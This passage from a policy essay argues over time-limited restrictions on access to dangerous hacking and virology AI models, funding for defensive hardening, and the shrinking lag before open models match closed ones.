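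For the hacking model, a specific target and a limit on extensions answer much of this objection, and the restriction expires if officials do nothing. The virology rule is open-ended, and its supporters should admit that. It is defensible only because it covers a narrow skill with few legitimate users. If officials used it to keep general-purpose models closed, it would place a greater burden on everyone else and would no longer be defensible.

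Governments could also waste the time. In June, Axios reported that infighting in Washington and industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction makes governments more likely to neglect other defences, because it draws attention away from them. For example, a legislator who believes that access to a dangerous model is securely restricted has less reason to pay for respirators.

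The best way to avoid wasting a restriction is to commit the money for hardening when it starts. If nobody has paid for the engineers by the end of the first month, a three-month delay will do little for a water utility, and officials should say so openly. Threatening to release the model would put pressure on officials, but the utility's customers would suffer if the threat failed, and making that threat with a virology model would be reckless. A law that releases funding automatically when a deadline passes would put the pressure on the government instead.

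Toner also warns that several new threats could arrive at once. The three-month plan depends on enough skilled people being free to work on it. If the same maintainers must handle three capabilities in one season, they may finish none of the defences in time, and the plans would need longer restrictions or more people.

Restricting access can no longer buy time to build defences against hacking at the level of Mythos Preview, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. The time to prepare for the next level of capability is already running. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open model will match the best closed models of October 2026 by about May 2027. A defence that takes five months to build would have to be started by December 2026 to be ready by then.
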